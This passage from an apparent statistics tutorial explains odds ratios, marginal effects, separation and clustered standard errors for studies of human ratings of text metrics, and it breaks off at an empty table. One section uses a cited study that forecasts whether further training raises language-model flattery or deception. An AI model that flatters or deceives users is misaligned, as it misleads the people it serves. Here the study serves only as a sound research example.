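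## Reading an odds ratio

In the invented acceptance model, the log odds of acceptance are −3 + 6s for a metric score s from 0 to 1. The odds ratio for a rise in the score is e raised to the power of 6 times the size of the rise. The same curve therefore has an odds ratio of 403 for a rise of 1, 1.82 for a rise of 0.1 and 1.06 for a rise of 0.01.

### The size of the step

Statistical software usually reports the odds ratio for a one-unit increase. Here one unit is the full range from the worst possible score to the best, and few real texts are that far apart. With 600 independent ratings spread over the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio would run from about 52 to 3,160. For a step of 0.1, it would run from 1.48 to 2.24. Changing the step does not change the p-value or any predicted probability.

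Conversely, an odds ratio close to 1 can make an association look weaker than it is. Suppose a language model grades texts from 0 to 100, and the odds ratio is 1.03 per point. A difference of 20 points then multiplies the odds by 1.03²⁰, or 1.81, about as much as a step of 0.1 does on the invented metric.

Rescaling the metric has the same effect as changing the step. BERTScore's optional rescaling, for example, multiplies score differences by five if unrelated sentences average 0.8. If the slope on the raw scores is 30, a raw step of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 20. A step of 0.1 on the rescaled score is a raw step of only 0.02, so it multiplies the odds by 1.82. Readers need to know which version a study used to interpret its odds ratio.

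Many analysts therefore report the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in the score. If the invented metric's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, this odds ratio is e^0.9, or 2.46. Others use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which outliers affect less. If that range is 0.2, the odds ratio is 3.32. Both choices make odds ratios easier to compare between metrics with different scales.

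But the standard deviation depends on the sample as well as the metric. If a study compares only the best systems, its scores might have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the odds ratio would be 1.35 instead of 2.46, even with the same metric, raters and curve. An analyst could also raise the odds ratio by adding a few deliberately bad systems to the comparison.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) standardise in this way in *DSArena*. On their platform, users submit a data analysis task and vote for one of two language models' reports without knowing which model wrote which. Using 2,038 votes, they relate the choice to nine features of the analyses, such as running time and the number of figures. For each feature q, they take the difference in log(1 + q) between the two analyses and divide it by the standard deviation of that difference across all comparisons. The odds ratio for figures therefore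 refers to a typical difference between the analyses compared on this platform, and readers need the standard deviation to interpret it. With an odds ratio of 1.30, the odds rise by a factor of 1.20 when the number of figures roughly doubles if the standard deviation is 1, and by a factor of 1.44 if it is 0.5.

The unit can also change which predictor looks most important. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) examines how well five language models answer questions about local knowledge, such as a Serbian monastery, in various languages. Its main analysis is a linear regression, so the slopes are changes in the probability of a correct answer. On one dataset, the slope was 0.999 for the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question and 0.121 for whether that language shares a script with the language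 the knowledge comes from. Per standard deviation, the slopes were 0.088 and 0.056, so a ratio of eight to one became less than two to one. A full unit of reading comprehension means going from 0% to 100%, but most of the scores lay between 50% and 90%. For a yes/no predictor such as a shared script, though, the difference between no and yes is easier to interpret than a standard deviation.

### Odds ratios and probability ratios

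An odds ratio of 2 does not mean that acceptance is twice as likely. The following table applies it to three starting probabilities.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% | 1.05 |

If the starting probability is p, an odds ratio OR multiplies it by OR/(1 − p + p × OR). When p is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1, so the probability ratio nearly equals the odds ratio. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, say the two start to diverge substantially at a baseline probability of about 10%. Readers accept many more than 10% of the texts from most current systems, so treating the odds ratio as a probability ratio will usually exaggerate the metric's effect.

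The difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of probabilities also matters when comparing studies that use different methods. Yang and colleagues' figure of 1.28 for papers with a language-model judge is a ratio of probabilities. If 45% of the other papers included a human evaluation, 58% of the papers with a judge would, and the same comparison expressed as an odds ratio would be 1.66.

With ordered ratings, the same odds ratio corresponds to a different probability ratio at each cut. In the earlier five-grade example, raising the metric enough to double the odds at every cut multiplies an average text's probability of being rated 2 or better by 1.06, 4 or better by 1.58, and 5 by 1.87.

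Odds ratios are more convenient than probability ratios in one respect: if an analyst models rejection instead of acceptance, an odds ratio of 2 simply becomes 1/2. Probability ratios don't invert this way. In the last row of the table, the probability of acceptance is multiplied by 1.05, while the probability of rejection is multiplied by 0.53, from 10% to 5%. The same change can therefore look small or large depending on which outcome the writer reports.

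### Why pooling shrinks the odds ratio

An odds ratio can also change while the metric's relation to the ratings stays the same. Suppose half the raters are strict and half are lenient, and all of them rate the same mix of texts with low and high metric scores.

| Raters | Accept a low-scoring text | Accept a high-scoring text | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4 |
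| Lenient | 80% | 94% | 14 points | 4 |
| All | 50% | 72% | 22 points | 2.58 |

The odds of acceptance are four times as high for high-scoring texts as for low-scoring texts, among both strict and lenient raters. Among all raters combined, the odds are only 2.58 times as high. Strict and lenient raters saw the same texts, so leniency can't confound the comparison by creating or hiding a difference between high-scoring and low-scoring texts.

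This happens because the pooled probabilities, 50% and 72%, are averages of the two groups' probabilities, and the odds computed from an average probability differ from the average of the groups' odds. Averaging also makes whole curves less steep. Strict and lenient raters have equally steep S-curves that cross 50% at different scores, so the average of the two curves rises over a wider range of scores than either one.

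Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, define a measure as strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every group and in the pooled data. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of a response from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another of equal size. The difference in probability is 20 percentage points in each group and in the pooled data, but the odds ratio is 2.67 in each group and 2.25 in the pooled data. They argue that 2.25 is not biased as long as nobody mistakes it for the effect within a group.

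They also construct the opposite case. They enlarge the low-response group among the untreated people by half, so the treated and untreated people no longer have the same mix of groups. The pooled odds ratio is now 2.67, the same as within each group, but the treatment's true effect in the whole treated population is still an odds ratio of 2.25. Many analysts check for confounding by adding a variable to the model and seeing whether the odds ratio changes. This check can suggest confounding where there is none, as with the strict and lenient raters, and it can miss real confounding, as in this case.

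The shrinkage depends mainly on how far apart the groups' baselines are. With baselines of 40% and 60% instead of 20% and 80%, an odds ratio of 4 would become 3.81. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give a medical example in which a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.61 for both smokers and non-smokers, whose baseline risks of lung disease are 50% and 12%. In an even mixture of the two groups, the odds ratio is 0.65, and its log is about 15% closer to zero. They suspect that such shifts are usually small compared with sampling error.

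According to *Rothman diagrams* (2025), omitting a factor changes the odds ratio only slightly unless the factor is strong and the odds ratio is far from 1. This is true of the absolute change, but a modest odds ratio can still lose a large share of its logarithm. With baselines of 20% and 80%, an odds ratio of 1.5 shrinks only to 1.30, but its logarithm falls by 36%, slightly more than the 32% fall when the odds ratio is 4. Strong omitted factors are also likely in human ratings, since raters differ in leniency and articles in difficulty.

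### Comparing odds ratios from different analyses

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains the shrinkage through the hidden impression behind the rater's verdict, where any predictor missing from the model adds to the noise. Software can't measure this noise from yes/no answers, so it always assumes the standard logistic value of 1.81 for its standard deviation. If the real noise is larger, all the slopes come out too small by about the same factor. When the omitted predictor is unrelated to the metric, the fitted slope is roughly

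b ≈ β × √(3.29 / (3.29 + γ²v))

where β is the metric's slope in the full model, γ is the omitted predictor's slope, v is its variance, and 3.29 is the square of 1.81.

Mood checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 observations for each setting. The metric's slope was 1 in the full model, and the omitted predictor had a variance of 1. When the omitted predictor's slope was 0.5, leaving it out reduced the metric's slope to 0.95 on average. When the omitted predictor's slope was 2, the metric's slope fell to 0.61, so the odds ratio fell from 2.72 to about 1.84. This slope differs from the formula's 0.67 because the combined noise no longer follows a logistic distribution.

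Norton and Dowd simulated a more extreme example, in which adding two predictors unrelated to the others raised one odds ratio from 2.72 to 38.66. The added predictors explained most of the remaining variation, which rarely happens with human ratings, but the example shows why Norton and Dowd write that "there is no single odds ratio" for a predictor in a dataset.

This limits the most common way of controlling for a third variable, which is to compare the odds ratio before and after adding that variable to the model. Suppose a metric's odds ratio is 2.0 on its own and 1.6 after the analyst adds text length. The change in noise from adding a predictor can only push the odds ratio away from 1, so, as Mood points out, a fall towards 1 must come from the overlap between the metric and length. The overlap may be larger than the fall suggests. If the odds ratio stays at 2.0, length may still account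 for part of the metric's relation to the ratings, because the change in noise can cancel out the effect of the overlap. If the odds ratio rises, the rise may come entirely from the change in noise.

The same problem arises when comparing datasets or rating aspects, even when the models contain the same predictors. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in a metric's score goes with the same shift in raters' impressions of fluency and of coherence, but raters judge coherence less consistently, so the noise in their coherence ratings is 1.5 times as large. If the odds ratio per standard deviation is 2.01 for fluency, it will be about 1.6 for coherence. A researcher might conclude that the metric captures fluency better than coherence, when only the raters' consistency differs.

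Some comparisons are still valid, because the noise doesn't affect the direction of a slope and cancels out of the ratio between two slopes in the same model. If 0.1 on the metric adds 0.6 to the log odds and ten extra words add 0.2, then 0.1 on the metric adds as much as 30 extra words. An analyst can compare that figure between fluency and coherence even if the noise differs. An analyst can also rank two metrics by their odds ratios per standard deviation after fitting each one alone to the same ratings, because both models then leave the raters' leniency in the noise.

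### When the odds ratio within groups is the right one

In the talk *Logistic regression* (Buis, 2015), Maarten Buis replied to Mood that the odds ratio is meaningful even though it depends on the other predictors. He argues that a probability is an assessment based on some information, so if an analyst learns which raters are strict, the predicted probabilities should move closer to 0 or 1, and the metric's effect on those probabilities should change too. On this view, the odds ratios 4 and 2.58 are both correct, but they describe effects on different probabilities.

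For the invented raters, using the wrong odds ratio gives the wrong acceptance rate. One newspaper's only editor is a strict rater who accepts 20% of low-scoring summaries. An odds ratio of 4 correctly predicts that she will accept 50% of high-scoring ones, while the pooled value of 2.58 predicts 39%. Another newspaper sends each summary to a randomly chosen rater, who accepts a low-scoring one half of the time. Here the pooled value correctly predicts that 72% of high-scoring summaries will be accepted, while an odds ratio of 4 predicts 80%.

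Sun and colleagues want the first kind of answer. Their regressions include a strength for each competing language model, so the odds ratio for figures adjusts for which models wrote the analyses. A pooled odds ratio would partly reflect that some models write better analyses and may also draw more figures.

Buis agrees with Mood that coefficients from models with different predictors aren't comparable, but he disagrees about groups. If raters are more predictable in one group, he argues, a predictor can have more influence there, and the larger odds ratio describes this accurately. If the groups are rating aspects, his argument implies that the metric really does predict verdicts on coherence less well than verdicts on fluency. That is enough for someone who needs to predict verdicts, but a metric's developer still can't tell whether to improve the metric or the instructions to raters, which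 was Mood's concern. Buis presented the argument as work in progress that still needed a formal treatment.

### Predicted probabilities and average marginal effects

The simplest remedy is to report predicted probabilities at a few stated scores, as in the earlier table for the acceptance model. Readers can then see the size of the effect without knowing what odds are. If the model has other predictors, the analyst must either hold them at stated values, such as a length of 55 words, or average the predictions over the sample.

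An average marginal effect condenses this into one number. The logistic curve has a slope of βp(1 − p) at a text whose probability of acceptance is p. The analyst computes this slope for every text in the sample and averages the results. The calculation below uses five texts and β = 6.

| Metric score | Probability p | p(1 − p) | Effect of 0.1 in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.122 | 7.3 points |
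| 0.4 | 35% | 0.229 | 13.7 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 15.0 points |
| 0.6 | 65% | 0.229 | 13.7 points |
| 0.8 | 86% | 0.122 | 7.3 points |
| Average | | 0.190 | 11.4 points |

An increase of 0.1 in the score goes with an average increase of about 11 percentage points in the probability of acceptance. Raising each score by 0.1 and recomputing the probabilities gives almost the same answer, 11.2 points. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, dividing a slope by 4 gives the largest rate at which the probability can change with the score.

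The average marginal effect hardly changes when an analyst adds or drops a predictor unrelated to the metric. In one of Mood's simulated datasets, adding such a predictor raised the odds ratio from 1.87 to 2.73 and left the average marginal effect at 0.14. In Norton and Dowd's simulation, the odds ratio went from 2.72 to 38.66, while the marginal effect moved only from 0.197 to 0.203. The strict and lenient raters show why, since the pooled difference of 22 points is the average of 30 and 14. Norton notes in separate work that marginal effects in ordered models are similarly stable.

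Average marginal effects, however, are not stable across every kind of dataset. Mood's second example keeps the same slopes but lowers the intercept, so that only 14% of outcomes are positive instead of 50%. With both predictors in the model, the odds ratio is practically unchanged at 2.72, while the average marginal effect falls from 0.142 to 0.078. A metric will therefore seem to have a smaller effect on texts that people nearly always accept, even if the curve is the same. Campbell and Jansen cite stability across baselines as an argument for the within-group odds ratio.

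An average effect can also hide variation within one dataset. In Norton and Dowd's analysis of 16,278 American adults, each additional year of age multiplies the odds of taking a prescription drug by 1.04. It raises the probability by 0.78 percentage points on average, but this increase varies up to threefold with age, sex and insurance.

Anyone who wants only the average effect can fit a linear regression to the yes/no verdicts. In Mood's simulations, its slopes matched the average marginal effects from logistic regression almost exactly. In Bandarkar and colleagues' linear models of real data, a shared script raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.121 on one dataset and 0.133 on the other, and the average marginal effects from logistic regression are 0.124 and 0.137. Their study used a model to mark another language model's answers as right or wrong, but the calculation is the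 same for human verdicts. The two methods agree partly because all the predicted probabilities in the study lay well between 0 and 1.

A linear model does worse when predictions are close to 0% or 100%. For the five texts in the table, a straight line through the probabilities has a slope of 12.2 percentage points per 0.1 increase in score, close to the average marginal effect. But it predicts an acceptance rate of −11% at a score of 0 and 111% at a score of 1.

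### How to word it

Norton and Dowd recommend naming the other predictors whenever an odds ratio is reported, and warning readers not to compare it with values from other models or samples. For a metric, the report should also state the increase in score that the odds ratio refers to and which human judgments count as good. It should not imply that raising the score would change people's opinions. Sun and colleagues' abstract refers to features that "increase the odds of preference", but the study did not randomly assign figures to reports, and the body of the paper calls the relation an association. Differences in probability should be given in percentage points. Bandarkar and colleagues describe their 0.121 as a 12.1% increase in probability, which a reader could take to mean a rise from 40% to about 45% rather than to about 52%.

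Even a well-worded odds ratio doesn't show how reliably the metric tells good texts from bad, which needs separate measures. For the invented acceptance study, with 600 independent ratings, a correct report would be:

A logistic model of 600 ratings of news summaries used the metric score (0.4, 0.5 or 0.6) as its only predictor. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with 1.82 times the odds that a rater accepted the summary (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 2.24). The predicted probability of acceptance was 35% at a score of 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 65% at 0.6.

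## Standard errors and p-values when texts and raters repeat

The interval from 1.48 to 2.24 in this sample report is correct only if the 600 ratings are independent. They rarely are, because most studies ask several people to rate each text and each person to rate many texts. A standard error calculated as if the ratings were independent is then usually too small.

### The curvature of the likelihood

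The maximum likelihood estimate is the slope at which the logarithm of the likelihood is highest, and its standard error depends on how sharply the log-likelihood peaks there. The standard error is small when slopes slightly above or below the estimate fit the ratings much worse, and large when a wide range of slopes fits almost equally well. Moving the slope one standard error away from the estimate lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.5.

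For a model with one metric, the curvature at the peak is

Σ p(1 − p)(s − s̄)²

The sum runs over all ratings, p is the fitted probability, and s̄ is the average score, with each rating weighted by p(1 − p). The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of this sum. In the 600-rating example, the 200 ratings at a score of 0.5 contribute nothing, because 0.5 is the average score. Each of the 400 ratings at 0.4 and 0.6 contributes 0.229 × 0.1², so the sum is 0.915 and the standard error is 1.05.

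Ordinary logistic regression adds a separate term to the log-likelihood for each rating, even when several ratings are of the same text. Twenty ratings of one text therefore shrink the standard error as much as one rating each of twenty texts with the same metric score.

### Wald tests, likelihood ratios and the bootstrap

The p-value of 0.32 for the six invented ratings came from the Wald test, which divides the slope by its standard error and is the test most software reports.

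The likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without the metric and doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods. It doesn't use the standard error. If the true slope is zero and the sample is large, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of studies. For the six ratings, the maximum likelihood is 0.0400 with the metric and 0.0219 without it, so the statistic is 1.20 and the p-value is 0.27.

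Inverting this test gives a profile interval. It contains every slope whose log-likelihood, computed with the best intercept for that slope, is within 1.92 (half of 3.84) of the maximum. For the six ratings, the profile interval runs from about −9 to 48, while the Wald interval runs from −13 to 39. The Wald interval is always symmetric around the estimate, but the profile interval extends further above it than below because the data rule out strongly negative slopes better than very steep positive ones.

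The Wald test also depends on how the analyst writes the hypothesis. With 600 ratings, testing whether the slope is 0 gives a z of 5.7, but testing the equivalent hypothesis that the odds ratio for a step of 0.1 is 1 gives a z of 4.3. The square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic is 5.9 either way.

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulation. The analyst draws 600 rows at random from the 600 in the table, allowing repeats, refits the model, and does this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the slopes. The method needs a reasonable amount of data, because with only six ratings, more than half of the resamples have no finite slope estimate.

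The three methods give nearly the same results for a metric with a moderate slope and a few hundred independent ratings, but their results diverge when the slope is very steep.

### When a strong effect looks weak

The Hauck–Donner effect is a fall in the Wald statistic as the estimated effect gets larger. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) illustrates it with Walter Hauck and Allan Donner's 1977 table, which has two groups of 100 observations and 25 successes in the first group. The results below treat the groups as low-scoring and high-scoring texts and a success as an acceptance.

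| High-scoring texts accepted | Odds ratio | Wald z | Square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | 9 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 91 of 100 | 30 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 99 of 100 | 297 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The Wald statistic peaks at 91 acceptances and then falls, although the evidence for a difference keeps growing. The squared standard error of the log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts in the table. When only one high-scoring text is rejected, that count adds 1 to the sum, and the standard error grows faster than the log odds ratio.

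Yee proves that the Hauck-Donner effect cannot occur in a two-by-two table unless the log odds ratio is at least 2, an odds ratio of about 7.4. Few metrics have an odds ratio that large for an increase of one standard deviation. The effect is more likely to distort the Wald test of the coefficient for a system whose texts people almost always accept. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't have this problem, so a large coefficient with a large Wald p-value is a good reason to run it.

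### Separation

If people accept all 100 high-scoring texts, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Software can't reach that value, so it stops after some number of steps. If it stops when the log odds of acceptance for high-scoring texts have reached 18, it reports a slope of 19.1, a standard error of about 810 and a Wald p-value of 0.98. The likelihood-ratio statistic, however, is 152, which is very strong evidence of an association for a sample of 200 texts.

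The same thing happens with a continuous metric when some score splits the accepted texts from the rejected ones. If Ben had rejected the summary in row 4 of the first table, both ratings at 0.4 would be rejections, both ratings at 0.6 would be acceptances, and the two at 0.5 would be one of each. A steeper curve would then always fit these six ratings better. The likelihood is 0.150 at a slope of 20 and 0.243 at a slope of 50, and it approaches 0.25 as the slope increases further. Statisticians call this separation, or quasi-complete separation when, as here, the two outcomes overlap only at the dividing score. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* gives the general rule, due to Albert and Anderson, that finite estimates exist only if no weighted combination of the predictors separates the outcomes. Small samples, strong effects and rare outcomes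 make separation more likely.

The reported numbers are then arbitrary because, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, they depend on software settings such as the stopping rule. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends checking for extremely large standard errors, which are a simple warning sign.

The usual remedy is a correction that David Firth published in 1993. It maximises a penalised log-likelihood:

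ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

Here |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which holds the curvature terms for all the coefficients. As the curve gets steeper, p(1 − p) approaches zero for most ratings, so the determinant shrinks and its logarithm falls without limit. This drop eventually outweighs any gain in fit. *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) notes that Firth intended the penalty to reduce bias, and that Kosmidis and Firth later proved that it always gives finite estimates.

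For a two-by-two table, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each count. With all 100 high-scoring texts accepted, the odds ratio becomes 595. For the six altered ratings, the slope becomes about 18.5, or an odds ratio of 6.4 for a step of 0.1. Both estimates are imprecise. *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery*, a medical study, uses profile intervals from the penalised likelihood where possible, because Wald intervals are unreliable with sparse data. Collecting more ratings until the separation disappears also works, but *Bring More Data!* found this less efficient than applying the correction to the original sample.

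### Twenty raters on one text

Separation at least produces odd-looking output. Repeated ratings of the same text produce a normal-looking table with p-values that are far too small.

Suppose 20 people each rate the same 30 summaries, and the metric gives each summary one score. If a summary has a merit that the metric misses, such as a well-chosen quotation, most of its 20 ratings will be higher than the score predicts. The regression treats these ratings as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the metric, when they are closer to one.

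Let ρ be the correlation between two people's ratings of the same text after accounting for the metric score. The average of m ratings with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ has the variance

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent ratings would give a variance of σ²/m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to calculate how many students a study needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The correct standard error is therefore √6.7 ≈ 2.59 times the one the software reports. A z of 3 becomes 1.16, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.25.

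These 600 ratings carry about as much information about the metric as 90 independent ones (600/6.7). Adding raters would hardly help. As m grows, the information in one text's ratings approaches that of 1/ρ independent ratings, here 3.3, so 30 summaries can never give more information than 100 independent ratings. Spreading the same number of ratings over more texts helps a lot.

| Texts | Raters per text | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
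|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 6.7 | 90 |
| 60 | 10 | 3.7 | 162 |
| 200 | 3 | 1.6 | 375 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |

The design effect is larger when raters agree more, so instructions that improve agreement also make it more important to correct for repeated texts. Novikova and colleagues had three raters per sentence and an agreement of 0.45. The metrics capture some of the qualities behind that agreement, so the design effect in their data would be at most about 1.9, and the correct standard errors at most 38% larger than the ordinary ones.

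Raters and systems also form clusters. For a predictor that varies within a cluster, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρρₓ, where ρₓ is the correlation of the metric scores within a cluster. If a lenient rater sees a random mix of low- and high-scoring texts, ρₓ is near zero, and the leniency alone has little effect on the metric's slope. Clustering by system can be a bigger problem. If five systems each produce 200 texts, and metric scores differ mainly between systems (ρₓ = 0.8), then even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 9, so the 1,000 texts provide about as much information about the slope as 110 independent texts.

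### False positives in summary evaluation

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often researchers would find false differences between systems if they ignored repeated raters and documents. They collected five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by machines and one reference summary. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three crowdworkers rated the coherence of all 25 summaries in each block from 1 to 7. No one rated more than one block, so 60 people gave 1,500 ratings. The same design gave another 1,500 ratings for repetition.

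They then fitted a proportional odds model with random deviations for raters and documents and used it to generate artificial ratings. In these simulations they set the average differences between systems to zero but kept the variation between raters and documents. Any significant difference between systems was therefore a false positive, which a valid test would produce in 5% of trials. They ran 2,000 trials for each design, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary, and varied the total number of raters.

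When only three raters each judged every summary, the standard tests falsely found a significant difference in about 40% of trials. This happened with both the t-test and a randomisation test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but still treats the ratings as independent. With 60 raters, as in the paper's own study, the rate was about 3 percentage points above the correct 5%. It was correct only when each rater judged a single document and the analysis averaged the ratings for each document.

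The simulation depends on how much the 60 crowdworkers disagreed, so the 40% would be lower for trained raters with similar preferences. Steen and Markert compared systems, while a metric study estimates a slope, but the same mechanism applies. Three raters who happen to care about what a metric measures make it look better, just as three who happen to like one system make that system look better. A metric study also has only one score per text, which is an additional problem.

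Readers often can't tell how serious the problem is in a published study. Steen and Markert surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented a new summarisation system with a human evaluation, and 32 of them included no significance test. Of the 95 evaluations in the surveyed papers, only 26 fully described who rated what. A description such as "100 summaries with three ratings each" could mean anywhere from three raters to 300.

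### Mixed models

A mixed model represents the shared influences directly. For rater r and text t from system k, it can take the form

log odds of acceptance = (α + a_r + b_t + c_k) + (β + d_r + e_k) × s_t

The terms in the first bracket are random intercepts. A lenient rater has a positive a_r, a text that is better than its score suggests has a positive b_t, and a system whose texts are better than their scores suggest has a positive c_k. In the second bracket, d_r and e_k are random slopes, which let the metric predict verdicts better for some raters and systems than for others. The slope can't vary by text, because each text has only one score.

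The software assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. It estimates the standard deviations of these distributions, rather than hundreds of separate coefficients, and averages the likelihood over the possible deviations. The standard error of β then depends on the number of texts, raters and systems, as well as the number of ratings.

An analyst can build the model in steps, starting with random intercepts for raters and texts, which belong in almost any analysis with repeated ratings. If each text has only one rating, however, a yes/no model can't separate the text's deviation from noise, so the analyst has to drop the text intercept. The next step is to let the metric's slope vary by rater, since otherwise the model assumes the metric is equally relevant to every rater. Four or five systems are too few to estimate how much systems vary in general.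 With so few, the analyst can give each system an ordinary indicator term, which limits the conclusions to those systems.

Researchers disagree about how many random slopes to include. Steen and Markert follow the advice to include every slope the design allows, as do Howcroft and Rieser in their simulations. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of where people look in photographs, omitting slopes that really vary creates false positives, but including slopes that hardly vary can make real effects harder to detect or prevent the software from finding a solution. Others add only the slopes that clearly improve the fit, as *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes. For a metric, a by-rater slope seems worth keeping whenever there are enough raters to estimate it, because falsely claiming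 that the metric works is usually worse than missing a real effect.

A mixed model also changes the odds ratio, because it estimates the slope within raters and texts. If the text intercepts have a variance of 1.41, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between two raters' hidden impressions, a pooled slope of 6 becomes about 7.2. The slope is larger because pooling had shrunk it, as it did with the strict and lenient raters, and not because the metric has improved.

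In *Does it Swing?*, Datseris, Ziereis and colleagues (2019) asked 160 listeners to rate how much twelve jazz piano recordings swing. Each listener heard one version of each piece, either the original or a copy with the pianist's small timing deviations removed, doubled or inverted. In a proportional odds mixed model, removing the deviations multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.65 (95% interval 1.03 to 2.65), and doubling them multiplied the odds by 0.23. Professional jazz musicians gave much lower ratings than musicians who didn't play jazz (odds ratio 0.16), but the timing changes affected all groups similarly. The interval for removing the deviations implies a standard error of 0.24 for the log odds ratio. With the same number of independent ratings, the standard error would have been between about 0.12 and 0.16, depending on how many pieces each listener rated.

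### Cluster-robust standard errors

Another approach keeps the ordinary logistic regression and corrects only the standard errors. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains the calculation. The slope is still the pooled one, so it describes verdicts from a randomly chosen rater.

The correction uses the residuals, which are the differences between the verdicts (0 or 1) and the fitted probabilities. If a text has a fitted probability of 0.65 and all four raters accept it, each residual is 0.35. The ordinary approach in effect squares each residual and adds the squares, which gives 0.49. The cluster-robust approach adds the residuals within the text and then squares the total, which gives 1.96. If three raters accept and one rejects, the positive and negative residuals largely cancel, and the cluster-robust figure is 0.16, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary approach. The full calculation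 weights the residuals by the metric score, combines the squared totals across texts and scales the result by the curvature of the likelihood. The standard error rises if verdicts on the same text tend to deviate from the fitted probability in the same direction. The analyst doesn't need to specify ρ or assume normally distributed deviations.

The correction fails with few clusters. The squared totals come from a handful of texts or systems, so their average is very uncertain, and it tends to be too low because the curve was fitted to those same clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference*, warn that the most common version can be very unreliable for logistic regression. In earlier work on linear models, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), they found problems when there are few clusters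 or when the clusters differ greatly in size. A study with 1,000 texts from five systems has only five clusters if the dependence comes from the systems.

The p-value also depends on the reference distribution. *LOGITJACK*, the same researchers' add-on for the statistics program Stata, compares the test statistic with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. Stata's default uses the number of observations instead and usually gives too many significant results. With six systems as clusters and a test statistic of 2.2, the p-value is 0.079 with *LOGITJACK* and about 0.028 with Stata's default.

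### Resampling whole clusters

The ordinary bootstrap draws single ratings, so it wrongly treats them as independent. A cluster bootstrap draws whole texts. With 30 summaries and 20 ratings each, the analyst draws 30 summaries at random with replacement, keeps all 20 ratings of each one drawn, refits the regression, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on which summaries were in the study.

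Resampling texts accounts for repeated texts but not for repeated raters. In Steen and Markert's block design, no rater or article appears in more than one block, so the analyst can account for both by resampling the 20 blocks as units. A study that lets crowdworkers rate as many texts as they like has no independent blocks, so researchers have to plan the blocks before they collect ratings.

MacKinnon and colleagues study two alternatives for small numbers of clusters. The cluster jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, refits the model and computes the standard error from how much the slope moves. If the slope depends on a single unusual system, it will move noticeably when that system is left out. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all clusters but multiplies each cluster's contribution to the estimate by +1 or −1 at random, to simulate studies in which the true slope is zero. Five systems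 provide little evidence under any method. For the bootstrap, five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme result, so the p-value can't reliably fall below about 0.06, however strong the metric is.

### A coefficient that loses its significance

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both ordinary and cluster-robust p-values for a logistic regression that predicts whether further training of a language model on a given dataset will make an unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or deception, more common. The regression has four predictors and 2,336 rows, one for each combination of model, dataset and behaviour. One predictor, how often the model showed the behaviour before the extra training, has an odds ratio of 0.82 per standard deviation. Its p-value is 0.003 from both the Wald and the likelihood-ratio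 test, but 0.086 with standard errors clustered by dataset.

The two ordinary tests agree because both assume independence. The rise in the p-value to 0.086 corresponds to a standard error about 1.7 times as large. Clustering by dataset may not be enough, because this predictor has one value for each pair of model and behaviour, and that value repeats across datasets as a metric score repeats across raters. Clustering by those pairs would test the predictor more directly. Losing significance doesn't make the predictor useless. When Chen and colleagues tested the regression on held-out models and datasets, removing the predictor slightly lowered the chance of ranking a case where the behaviour increased above one where it didn't, from 0.797 to 0.782.

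### Significant and negligible

A large sample can make a p-value tiny even for a metric that hardly predicts anything. For example, if a metric has an odds ratio of 1.10 per standard deviation and people accept 50% of average-scoring texts, they accept 52.4% of texts that score one standard deviation above average. The table gives this metric's expected p-value for different numbers of independent ratings.

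| Independent ratings | Standard error of the slope | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
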